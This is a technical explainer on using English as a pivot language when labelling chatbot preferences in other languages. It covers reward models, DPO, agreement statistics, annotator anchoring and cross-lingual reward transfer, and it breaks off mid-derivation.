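# Pivot languages as the anchor for cross-lingual preference labelling

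## What does it mean to judge an answer in one language from another?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same instruction is better, or that they tie. Developers collect these labels from people or generate them with language models, and use them to train and rank chatbots. Most of this work has focused on English. When developers need labels for answers in Spanish, Telugu or Yorùbá and cannot find enough annotators or labelled data in that language, a common solution is to judge from English. The annotator or judging model then reads an English version of the instruction, the reference answer, the scoring guide or the answer being judged.

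In such cases English serves as a pivot language, a term from translation. A translation service needs 190 language pairs to link 20 languages directly, but only 19 if it sends everything through English. However, a text then passes through two translations, and each can add a mistake or an ambiguity. In preference labelling, the pivot language is the well-resourced language from which someone judges, and the target language is the one the user asked in and should be answered in. The anchor is whatever item in the pivot language the judge compares the answer with.

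### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Suppose a Spanish shop gives a chatbot this instruction: *Responde en dos frases a un cliente cuyo pedido se ha retrasado. Trátalo de usted.* In English: reply in two sentences to a customer whose order is late, and use formal address. Spanish speakers choose between *usted* (formal) and *tú* (familiar) when they address one person, and verbs and possessives change with the choice. The chatbot produces two answers:

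- Answer A: *Lamentamos que su pedido se haya retrasado. Si usted lo prefiere, le devolvemos el dinero.*
- Answer B: *Lamentamos que tu pedido se haya retrasado. Si tú lo prefieres, te devolvemos el dinero.*

Both answers apologise for the delay and offer a refund, in two sentences. Only A keeps to formal address, so the correct label is A ≻ B, meaning that A is better. Developers like such labels partly because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out, relative judgements are often easier to collect than exemplary answers from experts.

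The standard way to turn a pile of such labels into something a computer can optimise is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p$, and that A beats B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual next step, which is to write each strength as $e^r$, where the score $r$ can be any number. For an instruction $x$ the formula becomes

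$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, Rafailov and colleagues note that adding any amount that depends on the instruction alone leaves every preference unchanged. A model could score every answer to a Spanish instruction three points below every answer to the same instruction in English and still predict all the labels correctly in both languages. Its scores can therefore be used to compare two answers to the same instruction, but not necessarily answers to instructions in different languages.

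The formula does not allow for ties, so developers either drop tied pairs or extend the model, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) does.

Developers make a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single score, $r$. Training lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two, so wrongly ordered pairs influence training the most. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a chatbot to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

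Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model, so the chatbot's own probabilities act as an implicit reward. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a later refinement, calls DPO the foundation of modern preference alignment.

In both methods, the training record consists of the instruction, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't show whether the judge read the two Spanish replies or an English translation of them, so a mistaken label based on the translation still gets full weight in training.

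### Why the pivot is usually English

The simplest reason to use a pivot language is that preference data is scarce in other languages. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, assembled 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them to get Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese pairs. *CAPO* (2025) lists four earlier efforts to build multilingual preference datasets and notes that none of the datasets was public. It instead repurposed corrected machine translations, treating the human-edited version as the preferred answer and the raw machine output as the rejected one, with 100 samples for each translation direction. Governments have also begun to collect data. *compar:IA* (2026) describes plans to extend the French government's site for comparing chatbots to other European languages and collect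 tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each.

In *Cross-Lingual Auto Evaluation for Assessing Multilingual LLMs*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue for judging from English, largely because reference answers are abundant in English and scarce in other languages.

Another consideration is the competence of judge models, the language models that developers prompt or train to score answers or choose between them. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *mR3*, trained judge models on 72 languages and still found English the strongest language for prompting and reasoning. Researchers have also checked judge models most thoroughly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of the main archive of language-technology papers, found 650 papers on judge models, of which 33 used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource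 settings. Some of those 33 checked the judges in only some of their languages. In one, researchers built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where, the survey notes, such a check is least needed.

Hong and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that relying on English can help. On a Spanish translation of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a small Llama model picked the right answer 79.3% of the time after training on English pairs and 75.0% after training on Spanish ones. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 78.1% and 75.5%. But the Spanish pairs were machine translations of the English ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done with Spanish speakers' labels on Spanish answers.

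### What the judge reads

A judge, human or machine, may be given up to four things: the user's instruction, the answers, a reference answer that shows what a good reply looks like, and a scoring guide that lists what to reward. Anugraha and colleagues define their judge model as a function that takes nearly the same inputs and returns its reasoning, a short explanation and a score. Each of the four items can be in the pivot or the target language, which makes sixteen possible combinations. In practice, most setups use one of the five in the table.

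| Arrangement | Instruction | Answers | Reference answer | Scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native judging | target | target | target, if any | target, if any |
| Native judging with an English guide | target | target | target, if any | pivot |
| English instruction | pivot | target | none | pivot, if any |
| English reference and guide | target | target | pivot | pivot |
| Translate-then-judge | pivot | translated into the pivot | pivot, if any | pivot, if any |

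In native judging, the judge reads the instruction and the shop's two replies in the original Spanish, as shown above. The instruction contains *trátalo de usted*, reply A uses *su pedido* and *usted*, and reply B uses *tu pedido* and *tú*. An English guide adds a line such as "prefer the answer that follows the instruction, including its length and form of address" but doesn't change the Spanish texts. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses an English guide, on the grounds that a single English prompt keeps the test consistent and avoids flaws from translating the prompt.

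When the instruction is in English, the judge reads "Reply in two sentences to a customer whose order is late. Use formal address", followed by the two unaltered Spanish replies. When the reference and guide are in English instead, the judge reads the instruction and replies in Spanish. It also reads a model answer in English, such as "We are sorry that your order has been delayed. If you prefer, we will refund your money", and a scoring guide that reserves the top mark for two polite sentences in formal address. Doddapaneni and colleagues built their judge model, Hercule, for this second arrangement, and it also writes its feedback in English.

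In translate-then-judge, the judge reads only the English instruction and an English translation of each Spanish reply. A translator who adds no notes will probably render both A and B as "We are sorry that your order has been delayed. If you prefer, we will refund your money."

Some set-ups do not fit the table neatly. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of factual questions, the judge model receives one reference in the language of the answer and a second in English as a cross-check. Under the scoring guide, the judge model must not penalise an answer for being in a different language from the one requested, provided the central fact is right, so the researchers need a separate label for off-target answers. The wording of a guide can matter as much as its language, since a reply in French to the Spanish customer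 would be off-target but could still earn full marks under a guide like this one.

With a judge model, one must also choose the language it reasons in before giving a verdict. Anugraha and colleagues compared three setups: English for everything except the material being judged; the target language for the task instruction and guide, with reasoning in English; and the target language throughout. Plain reward models, by contrast, take an instruction and one answer and output a number, without a reference or guide, so the pivot language influences them mainly through their training labels.

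### English as an aid to writing

English can also come in earlier, while the chatbot is composing its answer, and researchers call this a "pivot" too. The best-known example is *PLUG* (pivot language guided generation), which Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed for models that were much weaker outside English. They trained a model to respond to a Spanish instruction by writing the instruction in English, then an English answer, then the Spanish answer, all in a single pass. In their notation, the model learns $p([x^p; y^p; y^t] \mid x^t)$ instead of the direct route $p(y^t \mid x^t)$, where the superscripts $p$ and $t$ mark the pivot and target languages. For the comparison, the researchers extracted only the final Spanish text.

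To test PLUG on instructions that were not machine-translated, the researchers hired professional translators to put the 805 English instructions of an existing test, AlpacaEval, into Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The translators were all native speakers of the language they translated into, and the resulting test is called X-AlpacaEval. GPT-4 then compared PLUG's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary training. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. With Meta's LLaMA-2-13B as the base model, PLUG won 53.0% of the Spanish comparisons and lost 27.6%; in Korean it won 64.1% and lost 19.9%.

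As in the second row of the table, GPT-4 worked from an English prompt but read the instructions and answers in the target language. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt asking it to watch for unnatural, halting or ungrammatical language, especially outside English. They also had two native speakers per language judge the answers to 80 randomly chosen instructions. On LLaMA-2, the speakers gave PLUG a lead (wins minus losses) of 22.5 points in Spanish and 47.5 in Korean, close to GPT-4's 25.5 and 44.2 on the full set. In Italian, they gave it a lead of 15.0 points, compared with GPT-4's 24.5. With only 80 instructions, that gap could be partly noise.

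Languages other than English can also work as pivots. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on PolyLM, a multilingual model, with each of the other languages as the draft language. Korean, the language PolyLM had seen least of, gained between 36.5 and 54.4 points, depending on the pivot. Spanish worked better as a pivot for Italian (a lead of 17.5 points) than Chinese did (3.1), although PolyLM had seen more Chinese, which suggests that it helps if the languages are related. Using Korean as the pivot made answers in every other language much worse, with Spanish ending 42.1 points behind ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues interpret these results to mean that how well a pivot works depends on how well the model knows it. The models are now outdated, and the size of these gains is a poor guide to current systems, but the reasoning still applies to the choice of a pivot.

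Even if drafting in English helps a chatbot answer in Spanish, English may not help a judge evaluate that answer. The customer still receives Spanish, so a Spanish speaker can reject the answer if the English draft made it worse. A judge working from English reads a substitute for the Spanish text, and any distortion in that substitute can affect the label. Zhang and colleagues measured the benefit of an English draft with judges who read the target language, so their results are not evidence for English anchors.

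### Accuracy, kappa and two kinds of agreement

To find out how good a set of labels is, researchers compare it with another set. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference label, which is a label that the researchers treat as correct. Suppose a judge goes through 100 pairs without ties, with these results:

| | Reference prefers the first answer | Reference prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
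| Judge prefers the first answer | 65 | 15 |
| Judge prefers the second | 5 | 15 |

The judge matches the reference in 65 + 15 = 80 cases, an accuracy of 80%. But the reference favours the first answer in 70 pairs, and a judge who always said "first" without reading anything would reach 70%. Kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance would produce,

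$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The judge picks the first answer in 80% of pairs and the reference labels favour it in 70%, so by chance they would agree on the first answer in 56% of pairs and on the second in 6%. That makes $p_e$ 0.62 and kappa (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. The judge who always picks the first answer gets a kappa of 0. If the two answers had won equally often in the reference labels, 80% accuracy would have meant a kappa of 0.6.

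Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two sets of verdicts. For scores from 1 to 5, Doddapaneni and colleagues use a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 in place of a 5 as a smaller error than a 1. Agreement figures also depend on how ties are treated, so they mean little unless the reader knows which rule was used. In the PLUG study, native speakers agreed with each other in 61.7% of cases when ties counted as a verdict, and in 78.0% when the researchers set ties aside.

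Agreement with a reference label differs from agreement across languages, and a judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on the same 100 pairs in English and in Spanish. If it errs on the same 20 pairs in both languages, its verdict never changes with the language, but if it errs on a different 20 in each, its verdict changes on 40 pairs, even though its accuracy is still 80% in both. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) reports a milder version of this in practice. On the ordinary, non-adversarial items of an English test, four judge models averaged 92.7% accuracy, with half credit for ties, yet 12.9% of their verdicts changed (the flip rate) when they read the same comparisons in Chinese.

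A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer will be consistent across any pair of languages where translation preserves which answer is longer. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a mean Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, which Fu and Liu (2025) obtained from five judge models over 25 languages. This statistic measures how consistent the verdicts are, but not how many are correct.

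The reference labels are also limited, because Yin made non-English tests by translating English pairs and keeping the English labels, as did Hong and colleagues. No such test can contain a pair like A and B, since the two replies have the same English wording and no English label could have separated them. A judge model that did not distinguish *usted* from *tú* would therefore score no lower on either measure.

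## How do human annotators use a pivot language?

A Spanish speaker who reads the shop's two replies can see that only one uses *usted*, so human annotators can supply a distinction that an English label leaves out. Whether they do depends on how much Spanish the project asks them to read. Some projects have native speakers do everything in the target language. Others hire bilinguals, who read the answers in the original language but the instruction or guidelines in English. A project can also translate the answers and give them to someone who reads only English.

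### What the annotator does

In *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) kept both the prompts and the annotations in Indonesian. Native speakers wrote many of the 522 prompts from scratch and adapted others from educational materials, websites, articles and essays. Five language models answered each prompt. An annotator saw the answers in random order, without the models' names, scored each from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and picked a favourite. The researchers converted the annotations into 4,099 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

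A bilingual annotator who works from an English instruction has to work out what it requires in the language of the replies before comparing them. In the shop example, the annotator decides what "Use formal address" requires in Spanish. Machine translation researchers use much the same procedure, called source-based direct assessment. As *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) describes it, the annotator sees a source text and a candidate translation, and uses a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the candidate conveys the source's meaning. If only the guidelines are in English, the annotator reads the instruction and the replies as the user would, but has to apply English terms such as "natural" or "polite" to another language.

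An annotator who reads only an English translation judges the answers as if the chatbot had written them in English, and can't tell whether an odd phrase came from the chatbot or the translator.

| Fault in the answer | Native speaker, all in the target language | Bilingual, English instruction or guidelines | Reader of a translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't do what the user asked | can catch | can catch | can catch if the translation is faithful |
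| It contains a false statement | depends on the annotator's knowledge | depends on the annotator's knowledge | the same, and the translator may add or remove errors |
| It uses *tú* instead of *usted* | can catch | can catch | usually misses |
| The Spanish is clumsy or ungrammatical | can catch | can catch | misses if the translator smooths it over |
| It is in French instead of Spanish | can catch | can catch | misses unless someone flags it |

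When a project translates its instructions from English, even a native speaker who sees only the Spanish version cannot tell whether the translator changed the request.

### Bilingual and monolingual raters in translation research

Researchers have compared bilingual and monolingual raters for longer in machine translation than in preference labelling. In source-based evaluation, a bilingual rater compares the machine's output with the original text. In reference-based evaluation, the rater compares the output with a human translation in the same language, so the rater needs to know only that language.

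*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) concludes that source-based evaluation is more reliable overall, citing a 2018 comparison by Bentivogli and colleagues. The main objection to references is that raters may mark down a good translation because it differs from the reference. *REBEAL* (2026) summarises a 2017 study by Ma and colleagues, in which raters given poor references showed a stronger bias and agreed with each other less.

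There is also evidence that the choice makes little difference. For *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators rated the same English–German systems using both source-based and target-based assessment, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.90. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.55 to 0.98. The correlation also concerns whole systems, while a preference label applies to a single pair. Two methods can rank systems in nearly the same order and still disagree about many individual sentences.

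A reference also sets the standard, so raters can't easily discover that it is worse than the output. This problem came up in the 2019 round of WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems. That round led to claims that machines matched human translators in three language directions. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) explains that the raters for German to English worked with a reference. The organisers therefore needed a second human translation to compare with the machines. *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations* (2023) still listed the choice between sources and references as unresolved.

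On balance, this work favours bilinguals who read the original, though not decisively. It applies only partly to chatbots, because a translation must convey its source's meaning, whereas many quite different replies could satisfy the Spanish customer.

### Native speakers who start from English labels

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) combines two of these approaches. One person labelled an English translation, and native speakers then corrected the labels. The study is about how chatbots respond when a user states something false. Its annotators marked phrases instead of choosing between answers, so the results are only indirectly relevant to preference labels. The annotators sorted the phrases into explicit refutation ("that is false"), indirect pushback ("possibly an oversimplification"), praise, and confirmation.

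The lead annotator and a colleague learned to apply these categories consistently in English by practising together. This took a long time, partly because the phrases are rare: a typical answer runs to about 47 lines, and only two or three contain any pushback. Training all ten annotators in the same way would have been slow, so the researchers used a different procedure for German, Chinese, Hindi and Yorùbá:

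1. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash translated the material into English.
2. The lead annotator labelled the translation and supplied reasons.
3. A native speaker read the user's prompt and the lead annotator's labels and reasons.
4. The native speaker marked phrases in the original line, with the rest of the answer visible in grey, and could keep, change, remove or add labels.

The researchers recruited two native speakers for each language from among themselves and their personal networks. Each pair labelled the same 200 lines, or 1,000 in total across the five languages. The researchers used Gemini to find lines likely to contain relevant phrases, and removed its labels before anyone saw them. They later compared the native speakers' labels with a fresh set from Gemini.

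| Language | English labels seen first? | Kappa between the two native speakers | Average kappa between Gemini and the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | no | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| German | yes | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | yes | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | yes | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Yorùbá | yes | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Native speakers sometimes overruled the English label. Both German annotators rejected "praise" as a label for some adjectives, such as *bildhafte* and *praxisnah*, translated as "vivid" and "practical". They also disagreed with the lead annotator about a sentence that called an association *überraschend* ("surprising"). Both Chinese annotators disagreed with the lead about a phrase meaning "can even be said to contradict". The researchers describe such cases as uncommon and attribute them to translation or to cultural differences in how people read a phrase. In the four examples they print,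 Gemini's labels matched the native speakers'. In Hindi and Yorùbá, when both speakers departed from the English label, the cause was a mistake by the lead annotator, such as overlooking a phrase.

In three of the four languages where annotators saw English labels first, the two speakers agreed with each other more than the English pair did. The Yorùbá pair agreed most with each other and least with Gemini. For phrases of confirmation, kappa was 0.87 between the two Yorùbá speakers, 0.53 between them and Gemini, and 0.71 between the English pair. Starting from the same labels could produce this pattern, but so could Gemini being weak in Yorùbá or the two annotators happening to think alike. We can't tell these explanations apart because the study had no non-English annotators who worked without the English labels.

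### How much a label seen first can matter

Experiments on other tasks suggest that the effect can be large. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using a fixed list of themes. Five people tagged each excerpt. In the group that saw no suggestions, a majority of the five applied 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested, compared with 81–87% in the groups that saw them. The share that all five applied rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggested tags in advance.

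The suggestions also changed the results. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when annotators saw GPT-4's tags as text. GPT-4 seemed to improve, because the human labels it was scored against now resembled its own. Its average F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident.

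These were crowdworkers on a subjective task where people didn't agree much to begin with. But trained annotators are also swayed by the labels they start from. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), five students with months of practice labelled the grammar of 360 English sentences. Two parsers, programs that label grammar automatically, both scored about 82% against labels that people had made from scratch. Against labels that people had made by correcting one parser's output, that parser scored 88–89% and the other 84–85%.

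The corrected labels were also worse. A student who had not worked on the sentence compared the two versions wherever they differed, and preferred the labels made from scratch in 57–64% of cases. This preference rose to 74–85% where the reviewer had accepted a label that only one parser had produced, and was much weaker where both parsers had made the same choice. Most of the harm therefore came from the quirks of individual parsers. A translation could also introduce quirks, and two native speakers who start from the same English label may both leave them uncorrected.

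Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) are more optimistic in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, to mark errors in English–German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. The translators agreed more with each other when GPT-4 had already marked errors. The researchers attribute this to the shared starting point and take it as a sign of higher quality. To test whether the translators were paying attention, they also planted nonsense in some translations and left it unmarked. Translators who worked with GPT-4's marks highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without.

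However, translators with help scored the intact version above the spoiled one in 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those without help. Those with help marked an average of 1.63 errors per segment, close to GPT-4's 1.51, while those without help marked 0.45. Professionals probably resist bad suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but when two people start from the same marks, their agreement can rise without their labels becoming more accurate.

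The kappas of 0.80–0.89 for the four non-English languages in *Pushback in a Haystack* thus measure agreement after two people corrected the same draft. Agreement between people working independently would probably be lower, but the study gives no basis for estimating by how much.

One solution is to show annotators existing labels only after they have labelled the material themselves. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of social bias in conversations with chatbots, does this with a judge model's labels. Annotators first work from the guidelines alone. Then, for the items where they disagreed with the model, they see its label and reasons and say whether the label is acceptable. The researchers report this second phase separately and don't count it as independent agreement. A multilingual project could show its English labels at the same stage and would still find most of the mistakes that the lead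 annotator's work can help to correct.

### Agreement on relevance, naturalness and truthfulness

How much a label can be trusted also depends on what annotators are judging. For the Indonesian data, Wiyono and colleagues compared two independent groups of native speakers using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that can also handle graded scores. Alpha was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, so the groups agreed very closely on whether an answer addressed the prompt and slightly less on how well it read.

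Both figures describe scores from 1 to 5, not choices between two answers. The five models differed considerably in size, and if some answers were plainly bad, raters would have agreed on them easily. Choosing between two decent answers is harder, as the modest agreement between native speakers in the PLUG study suggests. Wiyono and colleagues also caution that they had few annotators, drawn from a fairly narrow section of Indonesian society.

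*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) covered seven languages: English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yorùbá. English played a larger part than in the Indonesian project. The authors and annotators translated 20 English instructions by hand into each of the other languages, and models then answered in those languages. All 11 annotators who replied to a survey reported English as a native language, and nine of them also reported others.

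For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. Each pair took 12 minutes on average. Separating the criteria preserves information that a single label would lose. In 10.2% of the 2,205 pairs, the annotator preferred different answers on different criteria.

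Only one person labelled each pair, so there is no figure for human agreement. A second person reviewed the work, but a reviewer sees the first label and can be influenced in the same way as the annotators above.

Mikhailov and colleagues then tested twelve judge models from 2024 and 2025 against the human labels. They used macro-F1, the average of the separate F1 scores for "A", "B" and "tie", so that a judge can't do well by always giving the most common answer. The table shows the best judge's score on each criterion, averaged over languages, alongside the Indonesian figures.

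| Criterion | Indonesian data: alpha between human groups | *PRIMEAPE*: ties in human labels | *PRIMEAPE*: best judge, macro-F1 | *PRIMEAPE*: always choosing the commonest label, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.965 | 42.7% | 58.5 | 23.0 |
| Naturalness or fluency | 0.862 | 38.4% | 40.2 | 26.8 |
| Truthfulness | not rated | 72.4% | 53.2 | 29.4 |
| Safety | not rated | 94.6% | 46.1 | 39.4 |
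| Overall quality | not rated | 13.8% | 51.0 | 22.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on every criterion except overall quality, where the much smaller Qwen3-32B came first. In both datasets, agreement was higher on relevance than on naturalness. The gap is much wider for the judge models, although the two measures of agreement aren't comparable. Naturalness is also the hardest criterion to assess from a translation, so a project that relies on a pivot language has more reason to trust its relevance labels than its naturalness labels.

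The annotators may be partly responsible for the low scores on naturalness. They called 95.1% of French pairs a tie on naturalness but only 2.5% of Hindi pairs, and differences in the answers are unlikely to explain so large a gap. With 15 annotators for seven languages, one person's reluctance to choose can affect the labels for a whole language. On French naturalness, the best judge scored 32.9, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 48.8. The French and Spanish results also rest on little data. Annotators could reject pairs that they didn't feel able to judge, that needed too much fact-checking, or in which a model had refused to answer, and only 103 of 200 French pairs and 86 of 200 Spanish pairs remained.

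The judge models share tendencies that the human annotators do not. The best five had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other but 0.28 with the human labels. On naturalness, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In more than half of these, the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie. Having a second annotator independently label some of the pairs would help show who was right.

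The judges' written reasons don't help much to settle these disagreements. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people a judge's reasons without the instruction or the answers, and asked which verdict the reasons supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers identified the judge's verdict in 87% of cases and the human one in 2%. Since the reasons usually supported the judge's verdict even when annotators had rejected it, annotators who receive a suggested label with its reasons can't rely on those reasons to spot a wrong label.

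## What happens when only the instruction is in English?

A bilingual annotator can judge Spanish replies against an English instruction, and developers can give a language model the same task. In the shop example, the model still reads replies A and B in Spanish, so it can detect the difference between *usted* and *tú*. But if it learned what a good answer looks like from English labels, the method works only if the model can apply that knowledge to Spanish text.

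### Reward models trained on English labels

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on human labels in one language and used them, with no further training, to score answers in another. The instruction and the answer were both in the target language. They tested this on summaries in six languages and on dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, using texts and human ratings that already existed in each language, so they didn't need to translate a test from English.

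The reward models had two uses. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes many answers (typically 64 here) and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the scores train the language model itself. Native or advanced speakers then compared the results with answers from the same language model without a reward model, so a win rate of 50% means no benefit.

| Language of the reward model's training labels | Spanish summaries, best-of-n | Spanish summaries, reinforcement learning | Spanish dialogue, best-of-n |
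|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.4% | 65.9% | 52.0% |
| Spanish | 69.0% | 62.7% | 56.4% |

For summaries, English labels worked about as well as Spanish ones. In dialogue, which is closer to what a chatbot does, the English-trained reward model made almost no difference. The speakers judged only 100 best-of-n cases per pair of languages, so chance could easily explain both the 52.0% result and the gap between it and 56.4%. The paper's headline win rate of over 70% comes from using a Spanish-trained reward model to choose English dialogue.

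Judge models gave more favourable results. When Google's PaLM-2-L compared the best-of-n summaries, the English-trained reward model beat the target-language one in all five other languages, for example by 67.2% to 60.4% in Turkish. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up quirks of its training language, such as favouring certain words, and that these quirks are easier to exploit in answers written in that language. As weak support for this, they found that word counts alone predicted 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages. The English reward model was also trained on more data, about 14,000 rated summaries compared with 7,700–8,700 for each other language, but the quantity of data didn't explain how the other languages ranked.

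Hong and colleagues then tested newer types of language model on a wider range of questions, including safety, mathematics and programming. As the Spanish figures given earlier suggest, their English-trained reward models did better than those trained on the target language, by an average that they put at 3–4%. That average comes from models with 3 billion parameters. They also trained a Qwen model with 7 billion, and most of the advantage disappeared:

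| Test language | Lead of English training, Llama 3B | Lead of English training, Qwen 3B | Lead of English training, Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | +2.8 | +1.1 |

To explain the advantage of English, Hong and colleagues looked at how the models represent the same passage in five languages. A multilingual model normally keeps some distinctions between the five versions. Training on English preferences preserved these distinctions best, while training on Korean preferences brought the representations closest together. The researchers argue that preserving these distinctions helps a reward model generalise. This is plausible, but the non-English training data was machine-translated, and noisy text might also damage a model's representations.

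The reward models also produced training labels. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated four answers to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model selected the best and worst for DPO training. With GPT-4o as the judge, labels from the English-trained reward model raised the win rate in Spanish by 9.3 points. In all four languages, they did at least as well as labels from the one trained in the target language.

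### Do translated tests favour English-trained models?

Because Hong and colleagues translated both the test and the non-English training data from English, it's hard to tell whether English is a better language for learning preferences or whether original text is better than translated text.

The mix of questions also matters. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model was 26.7 points ahead on reasoning questions, which include mathematics and code, but 14.0 points behind on ordinary chat. Without reasoning, the average across the other three categories is 67.1% for the English-trained model and 69.9% for the Chinese-trained one. A correct program is correct whatever language it is explained in, so a high score on code is weak evidence that a model can recognise a good reply to a Chinese customer. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) raises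 a similar concern that chatbots' gains on multilingual benchmarks may largely reflect gains in English reasoning and knowledge.

A translated test can also make a reward model look worse than it is. *M-RewardBench* (2024), which covers 23 languages, found that reward models scored higher where the translations were better. Poor translations can therefore exaggerate the gap between English and other languages, even if they also lower the scores of a competing model trained on translated data.

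Anugraha and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on English alone. R3, an earlier family of judge models trained only on English, had the best results on the English RewardBench but fell behind on multilingual tests, including a translated RewardBench and the Indonesian preference data that native speakers wrote and labelled. The multilingual models that overtook R3 may differ from it in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training language. Still, an English-trained model evidently won't always outperform multilingual ones, even on a test translated from English.

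Translated tests probably exaggerated the advantage of English labels, but they didn't create the transfer. Wu and colleagues found transfer with untranslated texts and ratings, at least for summaries in well-resourced languages.

### The reward inside a tuned model

In the studies above, the reward model received the instruction in the target language. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, instead gave the instruction in English and left the answer in the target language. They also didn't use a separate reward model, because DPO allows a score to be calculated from a chatbot's own probabilities.

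To see why, let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to instruction $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model, from before preference training. Preference training looks for a model that earns a high reward $r$ without moving too far from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

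The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Now consider a model that takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that instruction add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

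If we put this expression for $r$ into the first formula, the part in brackets becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$. The first term doesn't depend on the model. The second, averaged over the model's answers, is a penalty that is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best model for that reward.

We can also read the result backwards. Given a model that has already gone through preference training, $\pi_\theta$, the reward it behaves as if it had learned is

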